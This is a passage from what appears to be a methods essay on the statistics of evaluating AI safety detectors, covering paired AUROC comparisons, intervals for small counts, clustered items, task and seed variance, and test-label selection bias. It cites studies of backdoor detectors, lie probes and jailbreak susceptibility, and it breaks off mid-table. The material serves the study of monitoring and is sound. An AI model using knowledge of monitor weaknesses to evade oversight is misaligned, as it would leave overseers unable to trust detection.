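At a more realistic size, with standard errors of 0.032 and a correlation of 0.8 between the two AUROC estimates, the standard error of the gap is 0.020, compared with 0.045 if the estimates were independent. A gap of 0.040 is then statistically significant. Testing the methods on separate sets would take five times as many items per method to reach the same precision. The errors of two probes that read the same activations are probably highly correlated, and those of a probe and a prompted monitor are probably less so.

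DeLong's method needs both detectors' scores on every item, which many papers do not publish. Hanley and McNeil's formula is a good substitute for estimating one detector's standard error. *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 1* compares the two methods on forty datasets from drug research and finds that they agree closely, differing most where there were only eight or sixteen positives. But the covariance between two detectors' AUROCs cannot be calculated from their separate standard errors, so a reader who has only the AUROCs cannot work out how much pairing reduces the standard error of the difference.

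Chen, Samuelson and colleagues (2013), in *On the assessment of the added value of new predictive biomarkers*, explain that DeLong's method requires both detectors to be trained and frozen, and the test items to be independent of the training data. In their simulations with 50 positives and 50 negatives, the method wrongly reported a difference 4.5 to 5.3 percent of the time, close to the intended 5 percent. The true AUROCs went up to only about 0.86, so the results are weak evidence about detectors with AUROCs near 1. The method also leaves out variation from retraining, so it compares only two trained copies. When Zeng and colleagues applied it to pooled cross-validation results, where each part of the data has its own trained model, it reported false differences 21 percent of the time after one round and 77 percent after 30.

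Pairing pays off most when a researcher also averages out the prediction noise. Wang illustrates this with HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, for models that solve about half of them:

| Analysis | Standard error of the gap, in percentage points | Gap needed for *p* < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per problem | 6 | 12 |
| Unpaired, averaged over many answers | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, one answer per problem | 4 | 8 |
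| Paired, averaged over many answers | 1–2 | 2–4 |

Language models of similar ability tend to fail on the same problems, so pairing removes most of the data noise, and averaging then removes most of what is left. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the prediction noise in paired comparisons was about twice the data noise. On a test of code understanding, however, data noise was larger than prediction noise when the models sampled their answers with little randomness. A frozen probe has no prediction noise at all, so only pairing can help. Wang's measurements all come from tests that mark answers right or wrong, so the gains may not be the same size for AUROC.

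### One or two items can set the threshold

Many papers on detectors report the true-positive rate at a 1 percent false-positive rate, which is closer than AUROC to how a monitor would run in practice. With 100 negatives, a 1 percent rate means one false alarm. The lowest threshold that allows only one false alarm lies just above the second-highest negative score, so the reported figure is the share of positives that score above that one negative.

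In an invented example, the three highest-scoring negatives score 0.97, 0.90 and 0.72. The threshold is just above 0.90, and 30 of 50 positives exceed it, for a true-positive rate of 60 percent. If the benchmark's makers had drawn an ordinary negative scoring 0.2 instead of the one scoring 0.97, the threshold would drop to just above 0.72. If 40 positives exceed that, the true-positive rate rises to 80 percent, although the detector is the same and its AUROC would barely change.

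The false-positive rate is uncertain too. If the threshold is the second-highest score among 100 negatives, the nominal false-positive rate is 1 percent, but the true rate is 2 percent on average, with a 95 percent range of 0.2 to 5.4 percent. With 10,000 negatives, about 100 score above the threshold, and the range narrows to roughly 0.8 to 1.2 percent. McNeil and Hanley (1984) showed how to calculate confidence limits for the true-positive rate at a fixed false-positive rate, partly by recomputing the ROC curve with items left out. An interval that treats the threshold as known, such as 46 to 72 percent when 30 of 50 positives are detected, ignores uncertainty in the threshold.

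### Small counts and zero errors

If a researcher sets the threshold on other data, a true-positive or false-positive rate is a simple proportion. The usual 95% interval for a proportion *p* from *N* items is *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*). It relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results is approximately normally distributed.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested this interval on 80,000 simulated test sets of 3 to 100 questions with known true accuracies. Even with 100 questions, the 95 percent intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5 percent of the time, and with fewer questions they contained it less often. The ordinary bootstrap, which repeatedly redraws the observed items with replacement and recalculates the score, also gave intervals that were too narrow. Some of the normal intervals make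 no sense, because they extend above 100 percent or have zero width when every answer is right.

They recommend either the Wilson interval, which asks which true rates are compatible with the observed count, or a Bayesian interval that starts by treating all rates from 0 to 1 as equally likely. For *S* successes out of *N*, the Bayesian interval comes from the Beta(1 + *S*, 1 + *N* − *S*) distribution. The Clopper–Pearson interval guarantees at least the stated coverage but is usually wider than necessary. Here are the 95 percent intervals for a detector that catches 19 or 20 lies out of 20:

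| Method | 19 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 85% to 105% | 100% to 100% |
| Wilson | 76% to 99% | 84% to 100% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 75% to 99.9% | 83% to 100% |
| Bayesian | 76% to 99% | 84% to 99.9% |

The alternatives hardly differ, and any of them is a large improvement. For metrics that are not simple proportions, such as F1, Bowyer and colleagues draw many plausible sets of rates for the four outcomes (correct alerts, false alerts, misses and correct passes) and calculate the metric for each set.

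Small counts are hardest to avoid when each test item is a whole model, as in the search for backdoors. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, tested a detector that examines how further training changed a model's weights, without running the model. The threshold is the highest score among a separate set of clean models. The detector flagged two of six other clean models. Both had trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate (the size of each training step), and they exceeded the threshold by only 5 and 6 percent. When Khilar rescaled each model's weight changes to a typical size before scoring, the detector flagged none of the six.

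No false alarms among six models is weak evidence of a low false-positive rate. If the true rate is *p*, the probability of no false alarms among *n* independent clean models is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The one-sided 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5 percent:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If a method raises no false alarms on six clean models, the 95 percent upper bound on its false alarm rate is 39 percent. For large *n*, the bound is about 3/*n*, so showing that the rate is below 1 percent takes 299 clean models with no false alarms. Before the rescaling, there were two false alarms on six models, which gives a 95 percent interval of 4 to 78 percent for the rate.

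The counts alone are also weak evidence of a difference between the two versions. Two verdicts changed, both for the better, which would happen a quarter of the time if each change were equally likely to help or harm. The explanation is more convincing, because a different learning rate alters the size of the weight changes and the rescaling removes exactly that difference. Khilar's result is therefore reasonable evidence that the rescaling fixes one known cause of false alarms, but the overall false alarm rate remains almost unknown.

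The threshold is also an estimate from a small sample. Khilar notes that the threshold for Qwen, one of the three model families, was set using a single clean model. If a new clean model is of the same kind as the *m* models used to set the threshold, the chance that it scores higher than all of them is 1/(*m* + 1), which is 50 percent when *m* is 1.

The rescaled detector also caught every backdoored model in a run with 50 suspects. Khilar made the suspects by combining only four trigger designs with different ways of hiding the backdoor and two seeds. Fifty independent backdoored models with no misses would put the upper bound on the miss rate at 6 percent. But if models with the same trigger tend to escape detection together, the number of independent cases is closer to four, and the bound for four is 53 percent.

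### Items that come in groups

Many detector benchmarks are built by filling a few templates with different names or facts, taking several turns from one conversation, or sampling many answers to one question. Items from the same template, conversation or question tend to be easy or hard together, so each new one adds less information than an unrelated item would.

The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how similar the results are within a group. If every group has *m* items, the variance of the average is larger than for independent items by the design effect:

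design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

Dividing the number of items by the design effect gives the number of independent items that would be equally informative.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect on mathematics problems that share templates. A small language model answered tests of 100 problems, each test using 10 to 100 templates. Qiu drew 1,000 tests for each number of templates and checked how often two types of 95 percent interval contained the model's score on the whole collection of problems.

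| Templates × problems from each | Standard deviation of the score, in points | Coverage, problems treated as independent | Coverage, whole templates resampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.7 | 99% | 98% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.9 | 92% | 97% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.6 | 69% | 93% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.2 | 51% | 85% |

The ordinary intervals were about equally wide in every row, although the real spread more than tripled. With a typical ρ of 0.74, the design effect for ten problems per template is 7.7, so the 100 problems gave about as much information as 13 independent ones.

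The last column comes from a cluster bootstrap. A researcher draws whole groups of items at random with replacement until there are as many groups as in the original test, then recalculates the AUROC on every item in the groups drawn. The interval covers the middle 95 percent of the results from a few thousand repetitions. To compare two detectors, the researcher calculates both AUROCs on each draw and records the difference, which preserves the pairing. Resampling individual items would break up the groups and treat near-copies as independent evidence.

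The cluster bootstrap is unreliable when there are very few groups. With two groups, *a* and *b*, the only possible draws are *aa*, *ab* and *bb*. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks from 12 software projects, Qiu's cluster-bootstrap intervals contained the true score 53 percent of the time when 40 tasks came from two projects, and never when they came from one. Low similarity within projects does not prevent this problem, since ρ was only about 0.04 here.

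Bowyer and colleagues also found that the usual correction to the standard error for grouped questions gave intervals that were too narrow on small tests. A Bayesian model with a separate success rate for each group had the right coverage, but they simulated the data from that same model, which favors it. Qiu instead estimated ρ from other questions and widened the ordinary intervals by the square root of the design effect. This raised coverage to 93–98 percent on the tests with several mathematics problems per template, but it requires earlier results from similar items.

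On the board that Ivanova and colleagues built, the task about deferring to a professor's hint has 1,196 out-of-distribution test items from 20 questions, or about 60 per question. Those items would give about as much information as 174 independent ones if ρ were 0.1, and as 39 if ρ were 0.5. Sampling more answers to the same 20 questions would hardly help, because even with unlimited answers the equivalent number of independent items would only approach 20/ρ, which is 200 for ρ = 0.1 and 40 for ρ = 0.5.

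## Tasks and monitored models as samples

On the board that Ivanova and colleagues built, the average that decides first place covers seven tasks, but most readers want to know which detector to use on an eighth. The argument that takes them there usually goes unstated. Written out, it has four premises:

1. A's average score on these tasks is higher than B's, by more than seeds and test items can explain.
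2. The tasks represent the cases in which people will use the detector.
3. The monitored models represent the models on which people will use it.
4. The detector with the higher average over those cases is the better one.

Therefore, A is the better detector.

Standard errors over seeds and items only help show whether A's lead on these particular tasks is real. Whether a higher average makes a detector better depends partly on what its user values, since someone who fears a single catastrophic miss may prefer a detector with a lower average but a better worst case.

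A leaderboard's tasks may not represent the cases of interest for two reasons. There may be so few tasks that the average favors one detector by luck, or the leaderboard's makers may have chosen tasks that suit one kind of detector. Adding tasks reduces the effect of luck but does not remove the bias if the makers keep choosing tasks the same way.

### Method-by-task variation

A ranking of detectors depends on method-by-task variation, which is how much the gap between two detectors differs from task to task. If detector A beat detector B by exactly 0.02 on every possible task, one task would be enough to rank them. The more the gap varies, the more the ranking depends on which tasks the benchmark includes. Tasks that are hard for every detector do not affect the ranking as long as all the detectors are tested on the same tasks, because a hard task lowers all the scores together.

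Here are invented gaps between two detectors on six tasks:

| Task | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's AUROC minus B's | +0.08 | +0.05 | +0.03 | −0.01 | +0.02 | −0.05 | +0.02 |

A leads on four of the six tasks and by 0.02 on average. The standard deviation of the gaps is 0.046, more than twice the average.

If the researcher had built only three of these six tasks, there would have been 20 possible sets. A leads on 16 of them, B leads on three, and they tie on one. All three sets on which B leads include tasks 4 and 6, the two tasks where B is ahead.

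Each of those small boards shares its three tasks with the full board, so the comparison makes small boards look more reliable than they are. There are also ten ways to split the six tasks into two separate boards of three. In three of these splits the two boards have different winners, and in a fourth, one board is a tie. *STRABLE* (2026), a benchmark for machine learning on tables that contain text, describes the general pattern by treating its datasets as draws from an unknown population. A board of a given size agrees better with the ranking on the whole population than with a second board of the same size, because the second board also has sampling error. So when two small boards disagree, either of them may still have the right order.

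### What more seeds and more tasks can fix

If every task has its own training runs, the variance of the average gap is

variance = task variance / *T* + seed variance / (*T* × *S*)

where *T* is the number of tasks and *S* is the number of runs of each method on each task. The task variance is the variance of the true gap from one task to another. The seed variance is the variance, on a single task, of the gap between one run of A and one run of B. Noise from the test items adds another term, which shrinks with more tasks or more items but not with more seeds.

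In an invented example, the gap between the scores of detection methods A and B has a standard deviation of 0.06 across tasks and 0.03 across seeds. With four tasks and three seeds per task, the standard error of the average gap is √(0.0036/4 + 0.0009/12), or 0.031. Increasing the seeds to thirty per task lowers the error only to 0.030 and takes 120 training runs per method. Using sixteen tasks with three seeds each lowers it to 0.016, about half the original error, and takes 48 runs. If A's true lead is 0.02, B comes out ahead 26 percent of the time in the original design, 25 percent with thirty seeds per task, and 10 percent with sixteen tasks.

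The formula does not apply when a researcher trains a detector once and scores the same copy on every task, as Kumar did with the probe for lies. An unlucky training run may then lower the scores on all the tasks together. If a seed shifts the gap by the same amount on every task, the variance becomes

variance = task variance / *T* + seed variance / *S*

and no number of tasks reduces the seed term. The table compares the two designs, using the same invented standard deviations.

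| Tasks | Seeds | Standard error, new runs for each task | Standard error, same trained copies on every task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 0.031 | 0.035 |
| 4 | 30 | 0.030 | 0.030 |
| 16 | 3 | 0.016 | 0.023 |
| 16 | 30 | 0.015 | 0.016 |
| 100 | 3 | 0.006 | 0.018 |

With three trained copies of each method, the error in the last column cannot fall below 0.03/√3, or 0.017. The errors of real detectors probably lie between the two columns, because a seed that hurts a probe on one task may help it on another. For a detector trained once and tested on many tasks, extra seeds therefore reduce the error more than the usual formula implies, especially once the leaderboard has a dozen or more tasks.

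The task variance has to be estimated from the observed gaps, which vary more than the true gaps because each also contains noise from seeds and items. If each gap in the six-task table had a standard error of 0.02, noise would account for 0.0004 of the observed variance of 0.0021. The standard deviation of the true gaps would then be about 0.041 instead of 0.046.

### Rankings on 690 datasets

Anomaly detection on ordinary tabular data has enough tasks to measure how rankings change as tasks are added, which no safety leaderboard has. *Why Ranking Anomaly Detection Algorithms Isn't as Reliable as You May Think* (Klüttermann, Rutinowski and colleagues, 2026) compared seven algorithms on 690 datasets from the OddBench collection. The algorithms include k-nearest neighbors, which scores a data point by its distance from the points closest to it, and isolation forests, which score a point by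 how few random splits separate it from the rest.

They varied the datasets, the metric, the hyperparameters (the settings that a user chooses before training) and the seeds, changing one of these at a time. Unless they were studying the number of datasets, each setting used a random 100 of the 690. Their measure of rank instability is the standard deviation of an algorithm's rank across settings, averaged over the seven algorithms:

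instability = mean over algorithms of (standard deviation over settings of the algorithm's rank)

Five of the seven algorithms came first in more than 10 percent of the 1,016 settings. For any of these five competitive algorithms, trying at most eight random settings was enough to find one in which it won. But of the two weak algorithms, one came first in only one setting and the other in none.

On a scale from 1 to 7, the instability was about 0.34, roughly a fifth of the 1.51 span between the algorithms' lowest and highest average ranks (3.37 and 4.88). "Rank" here apparently means an algorithm's average rank over the datasets in a setting, since final positions could hardly be so stable when five different algorithms came first at some point.

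That reading also allows a rough check. An algorithm's rank on a single dataset must have a standard deviation of nearly 2, because the numbers 1 to 7 have a standard deviation of 2 and the seven average ranks are close together. Its average rank over *T* random datasets then has a standard deviation of about 2/√*T*, which is 0.2 for 100 datasets and 0.14 for 200. For nine datasets it would be about 0.65, more than two fifths of the gap in average rank between the best and worst algorithms.

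Seeds made almost no difference in Klüttermann and colleagues' results, but their design partly explains this. Several of the algorithms, including k-nearest neighbors, train without random choices. Each algorithm also has to be fitted separately to each dataset, so seed noise averages out over 100 datasets as well as over runs. The result is good evidence that seeds can be ignored on large benchmarks of that kind, but much weaker evidence that they can be ignored for a probe that a researcher trains once and tests on five tasks.

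Rankings also depend on the choice of datasets in a field where training is more random. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (Omi, Bae and colleagues, 2026) compared ten algorithms that learn to control robots and play games from stored records. For 57 of its datasets, the paper checked whether the winner on thousands of random subsets matched the winner on all 57. The winner differed on 25 percent of subsets with 10 datasets, 21 percent with 15, 15 percent with 20 and about 10 percent with 25, counting only subsets where two different summary scores agreed on the new winner. As in the six-task example, the subsets were part of the full set they were compared with, so benchmarks made of new datasets would probably disagree more often.

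### Whether safety boards need 200 tasks

Klüttermann and colleagues recommend at least 200 datasets, which reduced the instability to about 0.2. Adding more helped less because other causes, such as the choice of hyperparameters, remained. Few machine learning researchers come close to 200. *Benchmarking missing-values approaches for predictive models on health databases* (2022) cites a count from 2020 in which only 6 percent of empirical results at NeurIPS and 8 percent at ICLR, two leading conferences, used more than ten datasets. *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options* (2021) notes that the number of datasets usually depends on availability and the computing required, and little on statistical considerations.

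Detectors of deception or backdoors cannot be tested on 200 separate tasks because that many do not exist. Building a new task can mean designing a new kind of misbehavior and training models to show it. Splitting the existing tasks into variants would not solve the problem. If a researcher made 200 variants of nine tasks, and the gaps between detectors on variants of the same task had an intraclass correlation of 0.5, the 200 variants would provide about as much information as 17 independent tasks.

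The number of tasks a comparison needs also depends on how far apart the detectors are. In the example with standard deviations of 0.06 and 0.03, a true lead of 0.10 would almost never reverse on four tasks with three seeds each. A lead of 0.02 needs about 27 tasks to bring the chance of a reversal down to 5 percent. Requiring at least 200 tasks is therefore a poor rule for a safety leaderboard, since large differences show up with far fewer. But the study behind the 200-task figure does give a strong reason to distrust small differences on leaderboards with five or ten tasks.

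### Safety detectors that trade places

Method-by-task variation can be much larger among safety detectors than in the invented examples. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested detectors that look for unusual activity inside a model. They trained language models to answer questions correctly when the prompt contained one set of names and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it contained another. The detectors learned what normal activity looks like from easy questions with the first set of names. They then had to flag when a model was using the faulty rule on harder questions, with names they had not encountered.

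Two of these detectors use the same scoring rule, the local outlier factor, which measures how isolated a point is compared with its neighbors. One applies it to the model's activations and the other to attributions, which estimate how much replacing each attention head's output with its average would change the model's answer. The table shows their AUROCs on Mistral 7B, an open model, for the nine datasets with results for both.

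| Dataset | Activations | Attributions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of a text | 0.658 | 0.432 | +0.226 |
| Modular addition | 0.999 | 0.885 | +0.114 |
| Multiplication | 0.993 | 0.900 | +0.093 |
| City populations | 0.987 | 0.909 | +0.078 |
| Subtraction | 0.999 | 0.974 | +0.025 |
| Addition | 0.999 | 0.981 | +0.018 |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.846 | 0.853 | −0.007 |
| Science questions | 0.619 | 0.642 | −0.023 |
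| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.513 | 0.957 | −0.444 |

The gap averages +0.009, with a standard deviation of 0.19, so the overall winner depends on which datasets are included. In the paper's averages, attributions lead by 0.850 to 0.846, but the attribution average includes a tenth dataset, on squaring numbers, for which the activation detector has no result. On the nine shared datasets, activations lead by 0.846 to 0.837. Johnston and colleagues also report that Mistral never properly learned the faulty behavior for modular addition, which is a good reason to leave that dataset out. On the remaining eight, attributions lead again, by 0.831 to 0.827. All three comparisons are defensible summaries of nearly the same data. It is far more useful to know that one detector is nearly perfect on the sentence task and the other is no better than chance, which the averages don't show.

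The gap between two detectors tends to vary less across tasks when the detectors are similar. The AUROCs of two activation detectors with different scoring rules had a correlation of 0.97 across datasets and layers, compared with 0.60 for an activation detector and an attribution detector. A benchmark with few tasks may therefore be enough to compare two versions of a probe, but not to compare a probe with a very different detector, which is usually the comparison people care about more.

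Hallucination detectors show the same pattern. Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues (2025), in *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?*, built artificial answers with known faults and tested three statistics of a model's internal state. Two of them, the hidden score and matrix entropy, measure how spread out the activations are. The attention score measures how much each token attends to itself. For answers with large numerical errors, the AUROCs were:

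| Subject | Hidden score | Matrix entropy | Attention score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Dates in history | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| Counting words | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.65 |

For the smallest errors about history, the hidden score instead beat the attention score, 0.66 to 0.61. The kind of fault mattered even more. Matrix entropy detected self-contradictory answers almost perfectly in all three subjects, while the hidden score had an AUROC of 0.00. A user who knew about this kind of fault could reverse the sign of the hidden score, but it would then fail on ordinary errors. Yeats and colleagues report the best layer for each result, which makes all the figures somewhat optimistic but cannot explain a difference between 0.00 and 0.99.

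Changing how researchers obtain the test items can alter a ranking even when the task stays the same. *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (Vázquez, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which 27 teams built systems to mark the false parts of answers about images in English, French, Italian and Chinese. The test items came from three sources: random model outputs, outputs that a language model had helped to preselect, and errors written by people. For Chinese, on the metric that also requires naming the type of error, the ranking on human-written items had a correlation of 0.89 with the ranking on preselected items, but only 0.58 with the ranking on random items. The leading team also differed by language, with one team first in English and another first in the other three languages.

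Some of that disagreement is noise from the choice of test items. Even with about 1,200 English items, resampling gave the leading team a 95 percent interval for its rank that ran from first to tenth. But the three Chinese sets are similar in size (352 to 458 items), so noise alone probably does not explain why the random outputs gave such a different ranking. The low correlation is more worrying because, of the three sets, the random outputs are the closest to what a detector would encounter in use.

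### Monitored models as samples

A ranking can also depend on the monitored model. On the sentiment dataset, the activation detector beat the attribution detector by 0.658 to 0.432 when the monitored model was Mistral. With the same task, detectors and scoring rule, it lost by 0.488 to 0.659 on Llama 3.1 8B, which had also learned the faulty behavior.

Johnston and colleagues noticed that detection was generally harder on Llama, the more capable of their two models, but they declined to infer a trend from a single pair of models. They trained one copy of each model on each dataset, so the difference could come from the two model families or from these particular copies. To support a claim about a type of model, a researcher needs several models of that type.

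Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, measured how much models trained the same way can differ. They studied 150 safety-trained models with a billion parameters each. The models came from 25 data recipes (ways of selecting and mixing the training text), with three initial training runs per recipe and two separate safety-training runs from each of those. They then compared every pair of recipes by how often the models failed to refuse harmful requests. In 23.4 percent of comparisons, testing one model from each recipe ranked the two recipes in the opposite order from testing all six.

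Estimating a recipe's average from a single model gave a standard error of 3.44 percentage points. The recipes' averages had a standard deviation of 3.5 points, so the noise was about as large as the differences the comparison was meant to detect. If both are normally distributed, noise of that size should reverse about a quarter of comparisons, which fits the observed figure well. Using three separately trained models per recipe cut the standard error to 1.99 points.

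Chang and colleagues got the 23.4 percent figure by comparing groups of models with each other, so it does not estimate how often detector rankings reverse. Two detectors on a leaderboard usually examine the same model. If that model is easy to monitor, both detectors score higher, and much of the model's effect cancels in the difference between their scores. Method-by-model variation remains, as in the sentiment example, and nobody has measured it for safety detectors on anything like 150 models. The figure applies more directly to claims that a detector works better on one type of model than on another, because those claims compare different models, whose individual effects do not cancel.

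If detectors are tested on every combination of *T* tasks and *M* monitored models, the variance of the average gap is

variance = task variance / *T* + model variance / *M* + remaining variance / (*T* × *M*)

where the model variance is the variance of the gap from one monitored model to another. A board with one monitored model has *M* = 1, so the whole model variance stays in the result however many tasks it has. If the gap's standard deviation across models were 0.04 (an invented figure), the standard error could not fall below 0.04 with one model, or below 0.02 with four.

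*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) found this kind of limit on real leaderboards for AI agents. The leaderboards rank models, each of which works through a scaffold, the software that connects it to its tools. Most of the benchmarks had only two or three scaffolds. The paper measures reliability, from 0 to 1, as the share of the variance in scores that reflects lasting differences between models. Across nine benchmarks, unlimited extra tasks of the same kind would have raised reliability by at most 0.10. On one web-browsing benchmark with 300 tasks, it would have risen from 0.148 to 0.153. Spreading a fixed number of tasks over all nine benchmarks instead of one raised the projected reliability from 0.44 to 0.75. The monitored model on a detector board plays the same role as the scaffold on these leaderboards, so a board with many tasks and one model would probably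 gain more from adding models than from adding tasks.

### Nobody draws the tasks at random

All these formulas treat tasks and models as random draws from a population. But researchers build the tasks they think of or reuse existing datasets, and there is no list of all possible deception tasks to sample from. A critic can fairly conclude that a standard error over seven hand-picked tasks has no exact meaning.

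The criticism is factually correct. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed how items were chosen for 445 language model benchmarks. Only 17.1 percent used any random sampling. Another 12.3 percent took all their items from easily available data, and 27.0 percent took some of them that way. Only 16.0 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Tasks are much harder to sample than items, so they are unlikely to be chosen any more randomly.

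But dropping the standard error does not remove the problem, because anyone who recommends A for a new task already assumes that the leaderboard's tasks are a fair guide to it. A researcher who rejects that assumption can still report, without a standard error over tasks, that A beat B on these seven tasks, but that result gives no reason to choose A for an eighth. The standard error shows how uncertain the recommendation would be even if the assumption held. If A's lead is smaller than the standard error, showing that the tasks were well chosen will not make the recommendation reliable.

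A lead that is large compared with the standard error can still mislead, because the formula doesn't account for nonrandom selection. If the benchmark's makers favored tasks that suit one kind of detector, the average gap is biased, and adding more tasks of the same sort shrinks the standard error without removing the bias. The standard error itself is too small if the tasks resemble each other more than future cases do, and it can be too large if the makers deliberately chose tasks as different from each other as possible.

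Omi and colleagues grouped their 57 datasets by who or what had produced the records, such as people, hand-written programs or trained policies, and ranked the algorithms on each group. They measured agreement between the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. τ averaged 0.16 to 0.17 between these groups, compared with about 0.26 between random groups of the same sizes. Both figures are low because most of the groups had only four to eight datasets. The difference is rough evidence that datasets from a single source are a worse guide to rankings on other datasets than their number implies.

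*A Statistical Framework for Hypothesis Testing in Real Data Comparison Studies* (Boulesteix, Hable and colleagues, 2013) offers the most practical answer. It advises researchers to state the field of application and to choose datasets that reflect it before seeing any results. Stating the field lets readers challenge the assumption that the datasets represent it. Ivanova and colleagues do this fairly well, so a reader can treat their seven tasks as a sample of cases where reading the chain of thought falls short.

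When a leaderboard covers several kinds of task, reporting a separate average for each kind lets readers apply their own weights. Suppose that tasks 1 to 3 in the invented six-task table are about lies and tasks 4 to 6 are about hijacked agents. A then leads by 0.053 on lies, and B leads by 0.013 on agents. A leads by 0.02 overall if the two kinds are weighted equally, but B leads by 0.007 if they are weighted for a reader whose cases are 90% hijacked agents.

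## Tuning and selection that change the winner

Even on a well-chosen set of tasks, a detector's score depends on how thoroughly its developers searched for good settings. The developers of a probe choose its hyperparameters, the layer it reads, the wording of the training instructions and the checkpoint (a saved state from some point in training). They also decide whether a high score means a lie or an honest answer, and which run to report.

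Tuning choices, such as which layer to probe, differ from the chance variation between seeds. Anyone who retrains a probe may draw a new seed, so an average over seeds describes what they can expect. But people use the layer that the paper recommends, so an average over layers wouldn't describe the probe they use. A researcher who finds that layer by trying several on the test data and reporting the highest score tends to overstate how well the probe works. The same happens if the researcher trains five copies with different seeds and reports only the best.

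Choices of hyperparameters and architecture can have large effects. Hyperparameters still changed the rankings in the comparison of anomaly detectors on 690 datasets, and a better architecture reduced the Gemini probes' errors far more than selecting a seed did.

Even choosing the direction of the score after seeing the results can produce false gains. With 50 positives and 50 negatives, the AUROC of a useless detector varies around 0.5 with a standard error of about 0.058. A researcher who reverses the scores whenever the AUROC falls below 0.5 would report 0.546 on average.

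### The best of ten equal detectors

Suppose a researcher compares ten equally good detectors, averaging each one's score over three runs, and single runs have a standard deviation of 0.02. Each average then has a standard error of 0.02/√3, or about 0.0115. The highest of ten independent, normally distributed results is on average 1.54 standard deviations above their common mean, so the winner's score is too high by an average of 1.54 × 0.0115, or about 0.018.

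Although each of the ten averages is unbiased on its own, picking the highest introduces bias, because a detector is more likely to come first when its runs were lucky.

The same calculation applies to ten versions of one method, such as a probe with ten settings. The table covers the case where all versions are equally good and the researcher averages each over three runs.

| Versions tried | Average excess of the best, in standard errors | Average excess in AUROC | Chance of beating an equally good rival tried once |
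|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.007 | 67% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.013 | 83% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.018 | 91% |
| 50 | 2.25 | 0.026 | 98% |

The last column can be calculated by counting versions. If method A has ten versions, method B has one, and all are equally good, each of the eleven averages is equally likely to be the highest, so A wins 10 times out of 11. Even if B is better than every version of A by 0.01, A's highest-scoring version still beats B 72 percent of the time.

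The bias is smaller when the versions' errors are correlated, as they usually are when the versions are tested on the same items. If the correlation among the ten versions' errors were 0.75, the excess would fall by half, to 0.009.

Selection also yields real improvements when the versions differ in quality. If their true averages vary as much as the noise does, about half of the winner's lead over the average version is real. Researchers could measure how much of the lead remains with new runs on new items, and the new score would be unbiased as long as they report it regardless of the result.

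### Checkpoints chosen with test labels

Lu and Yan (2026), in *What Remains Without Leaking Test Labels?*, measured how much selection adds to the scores of detectors that look for unusual graphs. Each item is an entire graph, such as a molecule with atoms as nodes and chemical bonds as edges. The detectors train only on normal graphs because labelled anomalies are scarce. The October 2026 audit covers the 12 detectors in the UB-GOLD benchmark and nine newer ones, on nine datasets.

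UB-GOLD's code measures the AUROC on the test set during training and keeps the checkpoint with the highest value. Its developers disclosed that they had tuned hyperparameters on the test set and called their results upper bounds, but their paper does not describe the checkpoint rule. Lu and Yan inspected 14 other code bases and found that eight also used test labels to select checkpoints or hyperparameters.

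Lu and Yan used three rules to select a checkpoint from each training run. The first takes the checkpoint with the highest test AUROC, and the second takes the final checkpoint. The third takes the checkpoint that gives the lowest average anomaly score to a held-out set of normal graphs, so it needs no labelled anomalies. Because the training run and hyperparameters stay the same, any difference in score comes from the rule.

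Choosing checkpoints with test labels raised the average AUROC of the 12 UB-GOLD detectors by 5.12 points out of 100 over the final checkpoint (95 percent interval 3.97 to 6.24) and by 4.13 points over the rule based on normal graphs. Each detector gained at least 2 points on average over both alternatives.

Part of such a gain can be real, because the final checkpoint is not always the best. To measure this part, Lu and Yan repeatedly split the test graphs of eight datasets into halves. Choosing a checkpoint and reporting its score on the same half gave 6.50 points more than the final checkpoint, while reporting its score on the other half gave 2.86 points more. So 3.64 points, or 56 percent of the gain, disappeared when the checkpoint was scored on separate graphs. The remaining 2.86 points came from better checkpoints, but finding them requires labelled anomalies, which users of these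 detectors supposedly lack.

Lu and Yan ran two further checks on the same eight datasets, where the best-scoring checkpoint beat the final one by an average of 5.32 points on the full test sets over three seeds. When they shuffled the test labels at random, the best-scoring checkpoint still beat the final one by 3.80 points. This is an upper limit on how much noise could contribute to the gain, because the check did not apply the benchmark's early-stopping rule. When they took the best stopping point from one run and used it in a run with another seed, 2.55 points of the gain remained.

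Selection can change the ranking because it inflates some detectors' scores more than others. In the split-half test, the part of the gain that disappeared ranged from 1.12 points for one detector to 6.34 for another. A difference that large can easily reorder detectors that are a point or two apart.

The table shows the AUROC of five detectors under each rule, with their ranks among all 21 in parentheses. The last column comes from separate training runs with default hyperparameters.

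| Detector | Best on test labels | Final checkpoint | Best on normal graphs | Best on normal graphs, default hyperparameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVTGAD | 76.1 (1) | 71.0 (1) | 71.1 (2) | 66.5 (4) |
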